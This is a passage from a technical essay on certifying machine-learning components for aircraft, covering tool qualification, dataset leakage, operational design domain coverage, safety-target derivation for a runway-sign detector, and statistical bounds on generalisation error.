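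A test set is still a weaker check than a review, because someone who reads source code can see what it would do with an input that nobody has tried. Testing also left some of the standard's objectives unmet. Of the 23 objectives in the DAL C analysis, the team met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the executable code. For the remaining five, which include traceability and coverage, they relied on two dissimilar networks and a monitor that compares them. An applicant with only one network could not make that argument. An authority could then reasonably conclude that nobody had fully verified the training framework's output, in which case the framework would need TQL-3.

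In their earlier analysis for Level D, Dmitriev and colleagues place training at the system level and hand the finished model to the software engineers. DO-178C requires qualification only for tools that take over one of its processes, so an applicant might argue that the rule doesn't cover a tool used before the software process starts. The system-level standard, ARP4754A, would not fill the gap, because its objectives are black-box and do not depend on the technology. However, the same workflow counts the model as low-level requirements, which are a product of the software process, and this weakens the argument.

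### What a qualified training framework would prove

Suppose an applicant does qualify the framework. Its requirements would describe the training algorithm, and the central one might be the rule for updating a weight w,

w_new = w − η · dL/dw

where L is the loss and η is the size of the step. A tester could check this on a model with a single weight, f(x) = w·x. Take w = 3, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 10. The model predicts 6, so the squared loss is 16 and its derivative with respect to w is 2 · (6 − 10) · 2 = −16. With η = 0.01, the new weight should be 3.16. If the program returns 3.16, it passes. A full set of tests would repeat this for every type of layer and loss that the project uses, and would also cover loading data and saving files.

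None of these tests involves a runway sign. The developer also could not add a requirement that the model must read signs in fog, because the same program produces a different model from different data. Testing this would mean collecting the project's images, training its network and measuring the network's accuracy, which is a test of the model. Qualification would help an engineer find the cause of a poor score, since the framework would be an unlikely cause, but it would not show whether the score is good.

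### Tools that handle only data

Dmitriev and colleagues observe that datasets directly define how the system behaves, and they treat them as high-level software requirements. DO-178C makes no provision for this. Criterion 1 does not apply to a labelling tool because a labelled photograph never becomes part of the airborne software, and criteria 2 and 3 do not apply because labelling a training image verifies nothing. Read literally, the criteria exempt a tool that could corrupt every weight in the network. The automotive standard, ISO 26262, fits better because the route by which an error reaches the product makes no difference to the classification. The labelling tool therefore gets TI2 and, without a reliable check on the labels, TCL3.

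Aviation does have a standard for data, DO-200B (ED-76A in Europe), which covers aeronautical databases such as the navigation database that a flight management system uses to guide the aircraft. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) lists three sets of requirements that the data must meet, for data quality, processing and quality management. The standard does not apply directly to machine learning. It governs how data are processed between their origin and their use, and complying with it shows nothing about the data themselves.

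Some of the discipline used for navigation databases would carry over well. A waypoint has one correct position, and each processing step should preserve it. The box around a sign in a photograph also has a correct position, so the same discipline could catch a tool that shifts every box by 20 pixels. But it would not catch a shortage of foggy images, because that is a defect in the dataset as a whole and can exist even when every image is correct and no processing step has corrupted anything.

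The DAL C study partly addresses this. The team wrote requirements for the datasets, which must contain images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. Engineers tag the images, and a program called DataTrace links the tags to the requirements and counts the images for each one, so someone would notice if fog were missing. The published matrix covers 552 images, including 96 in fog and 48 in snow.

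The counts are less reassuring than they look, because a single foggy image would meet the requirement for fog as written. The conditions can also be combined in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 ways, so with 552 images, at least 744 combinations have no image, and fog at dusk at the longest distance could easily be one of them. The weather counts add up to only 480, but the time-of-day counts add up to 552, so either 72 images lack a weather tag or the matrix leaves something out. The team used the matrix to review the images by sampling, which could miss such a discrepancy. DataTrace could itself hide missing data, so it would fall under criterion 3 if engineers relied on it without checking.

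EASA's research project MLEAP proposes a grid for selecting methods to assess whether a dataset is complete and representative of the intended use, including its corner cases. These methods examine the data regardless of which tool produced them, so they could detect a shortage of foggy examples that tool qualification would miss.

### When the test confirms the error

Tests compensate for unreliable tools only if the test data are sound, and a single error can damage training and test data together.

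Suppose a camera records 100 taxi runs and saves ten frames from each. The frames from one run show the same sign in the same light, from slightly different distances. A splitting tool shuffles all 1,000 frames and sets 30 per cent aside for testing. Almost every test frame will have another frame from its run in the training set, because the chance that the other nine were all set aside is about 0.3⁹, or 1 in 50,000. The test therefore measures how well the model recognises signs it was trained on.

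Say the model misses 1 per cent of familiar signs and 10 per cent of signs on new runs, and the system can tolerate 5 per cent. The measured rate will be about 1 per cent, so the model passes, and in service it will miss twice as many signs as it should. A partial leak can be enough. If λ is the share of test images with a near-copy in the training set, the expected result is

measured miss rate = λ · 1% + (1 − λ) · 10%

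which falls below 5 per cent once λ exceeds 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

If the splitting tool's operational requirements call for a random 30 per cent of the frames, the tool met them, and verification against those requirements would find no fault. Validation could reveal the problem, but only if somebody realises that frames from the same run must go into the same dataset.

Dmitriev and colleagues kept the FlightGear and X-Plane images in separate repositories to prevent leakage. This protects the two networks' independence from each other, but keeping training and test images from the same simulator apart needs a separate rule. Their Faster R-CNN network reached an average detection precision of 100 per cent on its test images. A leak between training and test images can produce that score, although the score alone is not a sign of one. Only a record of how the team divided the images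 could rule out a leak.

Consistently wrong labels have a similar effect. If a labelling tool mislabels signs at random, a good model will disagree with some of the test labels, the score will drop and engineers will investigate. But if the tool labels every holding-position sign as an information sign, the model learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. Someone who labelled a few dozen test images from scratch would quickly find the error.

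### Testing the model instead of qualifying the framework

There is a good argument for leaving the training framework unqualified and relying on tests of the finished model. Take a fixed model f and m test images drawn at random from the operating conditions, with correct labels. The expected value of the average loss on those images is

E[ (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ] = r

where r is the generalisation error. Nothing in this equation depends on where the weights came from. It would hold if the training program were full of bugs, or if somebody had typed the weights in at random. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, also define verification by its result: auditable evidence that the model will still meet its requirements on inputs absent from the training data. Applicants already treat compilers in much the same way.

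The argument is correct about average error, but only under several conditions, and the applicant relies on other tools to meet most of them. The test images must represent the operating conditions, which depends on how the team collected or simulated them. The model must not have seen those images before, so the training and test sets must not overlap. The labels must be right, and the test harness must count errors correctly. The tested model must be the one installed on the aircraft, or the converter must have preserved its function. An applicant who leaves the training framework unqualified for this reason should therefore be able to vouch for the tools that produce and run the test. The present criteria either assign those tools TQL-5 or do not cover them.

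Shared software weakens the argument further. The training framework and the test harness may load images through the same library. If that library squashes every image, the model learns from squashed signs and passes its test on them, but receives undistorted ones on the aircraft. Testing the model with the aircraft's own image-processing software would expose the fault.

Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses fewer than 1 sign in 100,000, an applicant needs about 300,000 independent test images without a single miss. A bug in the training framework that affects only a rare situation could go undetected in a smaller test. Qualifying the framework would reduce that risk, but it would not prevent the same failure if the rare situation were missing from the training data. The DAL C study instead uses two networks trained with different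 tools. A bug in MATLAB's training software is unlikely to recur in the Python tools, so the networks would probably disagree and the monitor would withhold the result. In that design, each network needs only DAL D, where criterion 1 leads to TQL-4.

For most projects, effort spent on an independent test set will probably achieve more than qualifying the training framework would.

### Proposals for new criteria

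In *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) start from the traceability and coverage problems of neural networks and propose qualifying the tools to mitigate some of the known gaps in verification. They review how DO-330 and DO-200B classify tools, consider how well these classifications suit machine-learning workflows, and propose extending the qualification criteria for tools that manage data and tools that train models.

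The extension to data tools addresses the clearest gap in the present rules. The criterion has to cover tools whose output never goes on board but determines the behaviour of a component that does. It would also have to account for errors that affect both the training and test data, because the usual assumption that a later test will catch an error does not hold for them.

The case for qualifying training tools is weaker. A qualified code generator earns credit for traceability because each piece of code comes from an identifiable part of the design. Training preserves no such correspondence, so qualifying the framework could not make the weights traceable. It could only give more confidence in the process that produced them. That may be useful at DAL C and above, where testing leaves some objectives unmet.

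The runway-sign team plans to apply the proposal by qualifying its data-traceability tools, so that engineers can check less of the data by hand. This would be a fairly ordinary use of qualification, in which a trusted tool replaces human review.

### Tools in the newer standards

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing aviation's standard for machine learning. It gave its reasons for doing so in 2021 in a statement of concerns, AIR6988 (ER-022 in Europe). According to the summary in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, existing standards assume that people can understand a design and trace source code to functional requirements, and neither is true of a trained model. AIR6988 discusses possible approaches but, according to Dmitriev and colleagues, does not examine the objectives of particular standards in detail.

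The presentation also describes Draft 7 of the new standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still open to change. The draft covers models trained offline by supervised learning, up to DAL C. Its basic unit is the ML constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. The constituent would therefore include a program that resizes camera images on board but not one that prepares training images, although the standard also includes learning assurance for the development process.

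SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach as performance-based, treating safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is close to the argument for relying on model tests. Their list of ways the draft addresses safety includes requirements on performance and data quality, and objectives that become stricter as the effect of a failure becomes more severe, but it does not include tool qualification. The committee also wants to leave the existing standards unchanged, so DO-330 would presumably still govern converters and compilers, and its difficulties with data tools would remain.

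Dmitriev and colleagues compared the DAL C objectives for their runway-sign project with the 2023 version of EASA's learning-assurance guidance. They found no counterpart to the DO-331 objective that test procedures must be correct, and suggest that this may be a gap. Without such an objective, a test harness that counts misses as hits could go undetected. They also found that an EASA objective on verifying data only partly covers the objective that test cases must be correct.

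ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for road vehicles, includes provisions on AI development frameworks, the software engineers use to build and train models. A broader standard on functional safety and AI systems, ISO 22440, is in draft. According to ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ELISA lists the appendix under AI-based tooling, which suggests that it concerns tools that contain a trained model. Splitting tools and training frameworks usually do not contain one, so rules for AI-based tools would not necessarily cover them.

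## Setting the operating conditions and the tolerable error rate

A camera system that misses one runway sign in a hundred may be good enough to assist an attentive pilot but far too unreliable for an aircraft without a pilot. Engineers work out the model's tolerable error rate by starting from the harm a missed sign could cause.

Aviation already sets such numbers for whole systems. On large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition and 10⁻⁵ for a major one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives 10⁻³ for a minor one, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. Engineers divide the allowance among the parts of the system with a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can combine to cause the failure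 condition. Sensors get a share because manufacturers can measure how often they break, but software traditionally gets none.

### Whether a model has a failure rate

DO-178C assigns no failure probability to a program. EASA explains why in its 2024 guidance on machine-learning systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). According to the guidance, only hardware fails at random, whereas a mistake in a program gives the same wrong output whenever the same input comes up. Applicants therefore show that they developed the program with the rigour its DAL requires, and they leave errors in its logic out of the fault tree.

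A trained neural network also gives the same output for the same input, so an applicant could treat it in the same way. Pai accepts that its errors are systematic but points out that its inputs arrive with certain frequencies. Let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let e(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The model then has a failure probability,

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

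which equals the generalisation error when every wrong output counts as a loss of 1. Pai enters this probability in the fault tree, a departure from the recommended practice, which admits only hardware failures there.

Where the safety assessment has to be quantitative, EASA also says that the applicant's performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode of the ML component will occur. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

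The formula would work equally well for an ordinary program with a bug, so it doesn't by itself justify treating ML components differently from ordinary software. A better reason is that engineers fix the bugs they find, whereas an ML component goes into service with a known miss rate. Leaving that rate out of the fault tree would mean assuming the component is perfect.

There are still good reasons to be wary of the number. It is an average, so an aircraft based at a foggy airport may do much worse. It also changes with P(x), for instance when an airline opens a new route. An applicant might also offer a good test score in place of disciplined development, although the score is weak evidence that the software running the model has no rare timing faults. Pai expects regulators to require both a DAL and a numerical target, which seems right.

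The dispute has little practical effect yet for the most serious failures. Under the 2024 guidance, EASA will initially accept only ML components that contain no items at DAL A or B, and applicants may not lower the level of an item inside the component. EASA (2026) has consulted on a third issue of the guidance, which extends it to advanced automation.

### Writing the operating conditions down

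Nobody can measure a miss rate without first stating the conditions in which it applies. "Fog" and "dusk" are too vague, because two engineers could sort the same image differently. Each condition in the operational design domain (ODD) needs a quantity that somebody can measure and a range. For the runway-sign reader, part of the ODD might look like this:

| Condition in ordinary words | Measurable parameter | Range |
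|---|---|---|
| Approaching a sign | Distance from camera to sign | 10 to 85 m |
| Taxiing | Ground speed | 0 to 30 knots |
| Clear air to moderate fog | Visibility | 200 m or more |
| Daylight and dusk | Illuminance at the sign | 10 to 100,000 lux |
| Sign off to one side | Lateral offset from the camera's axis | 0 to 20 m |

The limits of 85 m and 30 knots come from Pai's example, and the other values are illustrative. A list of ranges is incomplete because the formula for the failure probability also uses the frequency of each condition. Pai calls a careful description of these frequencies a key requirement of the ODD and cites *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023).

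The ODD also determines which data the team has to collect. *Runway Sign Classifier*, the DAL C study, included a fog requirement that a single foggy image would have met. A stronger requirement would divide visibility into bands and set a minimum, such as 20 signs from five separate taxi runs, for every band and for every combination with the bands of the other parameters.

An operational design domain (ODD) with five parameters, each divided into five bands, already has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. EASA's guidance asks for test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not specify that level. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier project by EASA and Collins Aerospace divided an ODD into subspaces but judged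 by eye whether the examples filled them.

Stefani and colleagues propose a stricter procedure. Engineers first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then look for dependencies between the remaining parameters, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide what is left into bands, or bins, whose width depends on how critical each parameter is. Coverage is the share of the remaining combinations that contain at least one data point,

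coverage = (combinations with data) / (combinations required)

and it has to reach 1. If it does not, the team gets a list of the missing combinations, runs new scenarios to fill them and counts again.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its ODD includes the other aircraft's relative altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each) and the time until they are closest (60 bins). That makes 6.1 million combinations, without counting the system's previous advice, which is also a parameter. The team's 1.97 million recorded states could cover less than a third of them. The team cut the space by about 60 per cent by excluding combinations that cannot lead to a collision, such as a large difference in altitude when the aircraft are seconds from their closest point.

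These constraints follow from the laws of motion, so excluding the combinations they rule out is easy to defend. Most facts about weather and airports are statistical, so rare combinations can still occur. Stefani and colleagues would let an applicant drop them only if the authority agrees. They also describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour, since one data point per combination shows little about the error rate for that combination. Images pose a further difficulty because two photographs with the same distance, visibility and light can still differ in many ways that the parameters don't capture, such as dirt on the sign.

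### Complete data and representative data

Coverage and representativeness pull in different directions. A complete test set contains plenty of images from rare conditions, while a representative one contains each condition as often as it occurs in operation. Let p_b be the share of operations that falls in combination b, and r_b the model's error rate there. The overall rate is

r = Σ p_b · r_b

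Suppose that 2 per cent of the signs an aircraft meets are in fog, and that the model misses 10 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the others. The overall miss rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.69 per cent. A test set with equal numbers of foggy and clear images would give 5.25 per cent, which is far too high. A representative set of 1,000 images would give about the right average but contain only 20 foggy ones, too few to estimate the miss rate in fog reliably. The team can collect enough images in every condition and weight each condition's miss rate by how often it occurs, p_b, if it knows p_b from weather records and airport traffic.

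The average error rate of 0.69 per cent may meet the target even if the rate in fog is unacceptable. EASA therefore asks applicants to identify the regions of the ODD where errors cluster and to address them through the system's architecture or limits on its use. One such limit would be to raise the minimum visibility in the ODD from 200 m to 500 m. This would make the component less useful, and the system may also need a monitor to detect when the aircraft has left the permitted conditions.

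EASA asks applicants to list the sources of uncertainty and sort them into two groups. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as too few images taken in fog, and the team can reduce it by collecting more data. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise or careless labels. Some of it will always remain however much data the team collects, so the safety assessment has to make a conservative allowance for it.

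To keep the test data independent of the training data, no taxi run should supply images to both sets. If the ODD covers airports in general, the test set should include airports that are not in the training set. The team should also limit how often it uses the test set. If it compares 50 finished models on the same test images and keeps the best, that model's score will be partly luck.

### The W-shaped process

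Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements, design and code on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds machine-learning software for aircraft, adapted the V to machine learning in a joint project that ended in 2020. The result looks like a W, because the team verifies the model after training and again after converting it for the target computer. The table applies the steps described in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) to the runway-sign reader.

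| Step in the W | Work on the operating conditions and the error rate |
|---|---|
| Requirements management | Set the failure target, the ODD, the tolerable miss rate and the data requirements |
| Data management | Collect and label images, divide them into three sets and count the coverage |
| Learning process management | Choose the metrics, the candidate networks and the training environment |
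| Model training | Train and compare models on the training and validation sets only |
| Learning process verification | Measure the chosen model's miss rate on the test set and study its failures |
| Model implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Confirm that the converted model still meets the tolerable miss rate |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data match their requirements and that the team used them correctly throughout |
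| Requirements verification | Test the component and then the complete alerting system against the original targets |

The independent data check comes late because some mistakes, such as using a test image to tune the model, only become visible after training and testing. In aviation, independence normally means that the person who verifies an item did not produce it, so the engineer who chose the training images should not also declare them complete. The applicant does these checks, and the authority reviews the evidence.

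In practice the process is iterative. EASA expects the applicant to feed the measured performance of both the trained model and the converted one back into the safety assessment. If the margins needed for the generalisation gap are too large, the applicant can constrain the training further or change the system's architecture.

### From wrong frames to failures per hour

A test on single images measures an error rate per image, but the safety target is a failure rate per flight hour. EASA's guidance outlines how to convert one to the other. The applicant lists the component's failure modes, chooses metrics that reflect them, translates the metrics into probabilities and adds a margin for the generalisation gap. The applicant then works out how the software that processes the model's outputs changes those probabilities.

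Setting an error rate also requires defining a wrong output. This is fairly simple for a sign detector, but a model that estimates a quantity is almost never exactly right. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes an exceedance rate, which counts an output as wrong when its error exceeds a threshold. The thesis leaves converting this rate into a failure probability per flight hour for future work.

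That step depends heavily on how errors follow one another. For example, if a camera delivers 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, and a model gets one frame in 10,000 wrong, it gets about 11 frames wrong an hour. The system's alarm fails only after three wrong frames in a row. For simplicity, we assume that the system needs a correct output throughout the hour.

If each frame's error is independent of the others, the chance that any three particular frames in a row are wrong is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹², and the expected number of failures is

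108,000 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is just above the limit for a hazardous failure condition.

Now suppose that an error persists to the next frame with probability 0.9. A run of wrong frames then lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 frames on average, so the 11 wrong frames come in roughly one run an hour. A run lasts at least three frames with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The expected number of failures is

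108,000 × 10⁻⁴ × (1 − 0.9) × 0.9² ≈ 0.9 per hour

The model's error rate per frame is unchanged, but the alarm fails about eight million times as often. Testing the model on shuffled single images would not reveal this difference.

For a camera on a taxiing aircraft, it is more realistic to assume that errors persist from frame to frame. At 30 knots the aircraft moves only half a metre between frames, so consecutive images are almost identical, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on the next. EASA notes that processing the outputs usually improves performance, but the size of the improvement depends on how strongly errors in consecutive frames are correlated.

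Allowing more consecutive wrong frames before the alarm counts as failed helps only to a point. With a persistence of 0.9, the alarm would have to tolerate runs of up to 111 wrong frames to bring the rate down to the 10⁻⁵ allowed for a major failure condition. A run of that length lasts 3.7 seconds, during which the aircraft rolls about 58 m. If the cause is fog or a dirty sign, the error may last for the whole approach, in which case tolerating longer runs will not help.

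### Pai's braking-system example

Pai carries out the full derivation for an emergency braking system that watches for "No Entry" signs at airports. The paper considers only the function that alerts the crew, not the automatic braking. Pilots also watch for the signs, so the alert is an extra safeguard and its failure counts as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

The fault tree allows a 4 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missed detections per flight. An aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000, and states it as a limit per taxi operation.

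The next step is to find out how many images the network has in which to recognise a sign. It must detect the sign from up to 85 m away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking. That leaves some 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system examines 12 images in its detection window and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if seven or more images are misses. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

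P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai makes this the highest tolerable generalisation error and sets a stricter limit of 0.1 for the miss rate in tests. The difference leaves room for the uncertainty of the measurement, and it determines how many test images the applicant needs. At exactly 0.1, the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance.

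So the network may miss one image in ten, which ordinary detectors can easily achieve. The derivation can also reveal careless choices, such as those in an earlier safety assessment of the same system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, which accepted a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections for confirmation. By Pai's formula, that combination would miss a sign with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

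The weak point is the independence assumption, which Pai acknowledges is false because images from a moving camera are correlated. Pai defends it by arguing that it serves only to set the requirements. The applicant must then verify the component on realistic, correlated data. Pai also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a model that is always right, and the worst, a model that is always wrong, and that the derived requirements therefore meet the safety target by construction.

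That last claim is too strong for the limit on single images. Suppose a network recognises nine out of ten signs in every image of them, but never recognises the tenth. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, which meets the requirement, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. This network would still fail the full list of requirements, which includes that original limit. The limit per image is useful as a design goal and as an early test for rejecting bad models, but meeting it does not show that the system is safe.

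Applying the same formula to a more severe hazard shows how much the result depends on the independence assumption. Tightening the target 2,000-fold, from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷, lowers the tolerable miss rate per image only from about 12 per cent to 4 per cent. An applicant who accepted this result uncritically could claim that a mediocre detector meets the target for a hazardous failure.

Pai also leaves out false alarms, planning to add them later, and concedes that the present requirements are too optimistic. If four detections out of 12 were enough to confirm a sign, the system would miss fewer signs but raise more false alarms, and crews who hear many false alarms may start to ignore them.

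To verify the limit per taxi operation, the team has to record complete approaches to signs as unbroken sequences, not just single photographs. It needs many separate approaches, in the mixture of conditions that the ODD describes. Each approach counts as one test, however many images it contains.

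## Measuring the error on unseen inputs

A team would need about 15,000 separate approaches to signs, all without a miss, to confirm Pai's limit of one missed sign in 5,000. That number comes from elementary statistics and is the same for any network. Other methods are designed to give a guarantee from less data, or for every possible input, but they need stronger assumptions, and most give useless results for large image networks.

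Statisticians call the generalisation error r the true risk and the training error the empirical risk, and the generalisation gap is the difference between them. EASA treats a bound on the gap as a statement with two tolerances,

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap that the applicant claims, and δ is the chance of drawing such unlucky data that the claim is false. With δ at 5 per cent, a team that repeated the whole exercise many times on fresh data would make a false claim at most once in 20 attempts. Nobody can tell from a single exercise whether it is the unlucky one.

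### Held-out tests

The simplest method is to test the finished model on examples that nobody used to build it. It assumes that these examples are independent draws from the operating conditions and have correct labels. Write r̂ for the error rate on m such examples, counting each output as either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that r̂ is far from r:

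P(|r̂ − r| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives the number of examples,

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,445 images. If a model misses 4 per cent of that many images, its true miss rate is between 3 and 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Halving ε quadruples the number of images required.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, which makes it wasteful for rare errors. With ε = 10⁻⁵ it would demand 18 billion examples. A better calculation starts from a test with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that m independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ᵐ. This falls to 5 per cent when

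p ≈ −ln(0.05) / m ≈ 3/m

so a team that sees no failures can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/m. For 99 per cent confidence the limit is 4.6/m.

Xwing, a company working on autonomous cargo aircraft, had an airline making a little over 400 flights a week when *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) described the company's runway detector. If each flight supplied one trial, the airline would produce a little over 400 trials a week.

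| Failure rate to confirm | Trials without a failure | Time at 400 trials a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (Pai's limit) | 15,000 | 37 weeks |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 75 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 14 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

So testing alone can support the targets for minor failure conditions and, with a large fleet or a good simulator, perhaps those for major ones, but not the target for catastrophic ones.

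Even the first row understates the difficulty, because a model that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail the test. A model with half the permitted miss rate would average 1.5 misses in 15,000 approaches and have only a 22 per cent chance of making none. To pass nine times out of ten, a model would need a miss rate of about 1/28 of the limit. The team can design the test to allow a few misses, but it would then need about 24,000 approaches to allow one miss and 31,500 to allow two.

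Checking Pai's limit for single images takes much less data. The margin between the tolerable rate and the stricter test limit is 0.024. Only errors in one direction matter here, so ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ), and about 2,600 independent images are enough.

All these numbers apply to the overall average. Measuring the miss rate in fog to within one percentage point takes 18,445 foggy images. If fog makes up 2 per cent of operations, a representative test set would need about 922,000 images to include that many, which is another reason to sample each condition separately.

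### Using the same test images again

Picking the best of 50 models can involve considerable luck. If each model has a true miss rate of 5 per cent, the test set has 1,000 images and the models' errors are unrelated, the lowest measured miss rate will probably be about 3.5 per cent.

There is a simple correction when the team settles on its k candidates before anyone sees a test result. It divides δ by k, so that the chance of any one of the k estimates being badly wrong stays below δ:

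m = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

For 50 candidates, this raises the requirement from 18,445 images to about 38,000, which is a modest price.

The correction no longer works if engineers study the missed images and then retrain, because each new model depends on the test images. In the extreme case, they add the missed images to the training set and get a perfect score that is no evidence of how the model performs on unseen images. EASA warns that returning to an earlier step after testing may invalidate the test set, and that the applicant may then need a new one. Cima and colleagues permit testing several models on the same data only under careful control.

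Xwing addresses this by restricting access to the test images. A separate certification team keeps them, runs each model on them and sends back the results. If the developers are told only "fail" until the first "pass", the 38,000 images are still enough for 50 attempts, because the developers' next model cannot depend on which images caused the failure. A detailed score gives them more to adapt to. Durand and colleagues would also tell developers the general characteristics of the failures, but not show them the images. Developers could hardly improve the model without such hints, but they learn something about the test set from each one. The safest remedy is to test the final model on a fresh set, which the access policy makes easier because the certification team can hold some flights in reserve.

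### Many frames, few flights

The runway detector's test set contains 3,488 images from only nine flights. Images from the same flight share weather, light and camera, so they are not independent. If all the images were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the measured error rate within 2.3 percentage points of the true one.

A common approximation for the number of independent images that a set is worth is

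m_eff = m / (1 + (b − 1) · ρ)

where b is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between errors on two images from the same flight. Here b is about 388. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces 3,488 images to the equivalent of 88, and the margin grows from 2.3 points to roughly 14. If all images from a flight succeed or fail together, there are just nine trials. Nine flights without a failure would show only that fewer than 28 per cent of flights have one.

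The team needs more flights, because recording more frames per flight hardly helps. With ρ at 0.1, ten times as many frames from the same nine flights would raise the equivalent number from 88 to about 90. Xwing never puts images from the same landing in both the training and the test set, which prevents leakage but doesn't make the test images independent of one another.

Durand and colleagues deliberately trained their detector on all 65 airports where the airline operates, which they call healthy overfitting. The unseen inputs in their test are therefore new images of familiar runways. This test is sensible as long as the operational design domain lists those airports, but it would give little evidence of how well the detector recognises a runway that the airline added later.

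### Bounds from the training data

Bounding the error from the training data alone would avoid the expense of labelled test images, but it is difficult because training picks the model for its fit to those data. In effect, training selects from an enormous number of candidates, and the correction for k models has to cover them all.

A file of B bits can hold 2ᴮ different sets of weights. Putting k = 2ᴮ into the one-sided formula gives a bound for a model trained on n examples:

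gap ≤ √( (B · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Xwing trained its detector on 28,442 images, of which 5,000 were synthetic. Networks of this type have tens of millions of weights. If we assume 25 million weights of 32 bits each, B is 800 million and the formula limits the gap to 9,870 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this bound is useless. Lowering the bound to five points would take about 110 billion training images.

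Counting weight files exaggerates the problem, because many different files produce the same outputs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension depends only on the outputs. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way. A straight line can separate three suitably placed points on a sheet of paper in all eight ways, but it cannot do this for any four points, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. A family with a VC dimension of 1,000 can fit some set of 1,000 images perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on those images would be no evidence of accuracy on new ones.

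EASA gives one version of the resulting bound, where d is the VC dimension:

gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Other textbook versions have larger constants. With δ at 5 per cent, this one gives the following values:

| VC dimension | Bound on the gap from 1 million training images | Training images needed for a gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 360,000 |
| 1,000 | 8.7 points | 3.5 million |
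| 10,000 | 23 points | 35 million |
| 100,000 | 55 points | 355 million |
| 25 million | No bound | 89 billion |

For neural networks, the VC dimension usually grows at least as fast as the number of weights. The bound can therefore be informative for a network with a few hundred weights but not for an image detector. EASA also concludes from its first joint report with Daedalean that the bounds for large models are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

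The bounds are so pessimistic because they hold for every model in the family and every possible distribution of inputs. A large network can memorise random labels, so the bound must cover that case even when the network has learned to recognise runways.

Compression bounds are meant to reflect what the network learned. Engineers remove weights that hardly matter and store the rest with fewer bits, which makes B in the formula much smaller. But for the bound to give a gap of five percentage points with one million images, the entire network would have to fit into about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. The bound also applies only to the compressed network, so the applicant has to install that network or show separately that the original performs as well.

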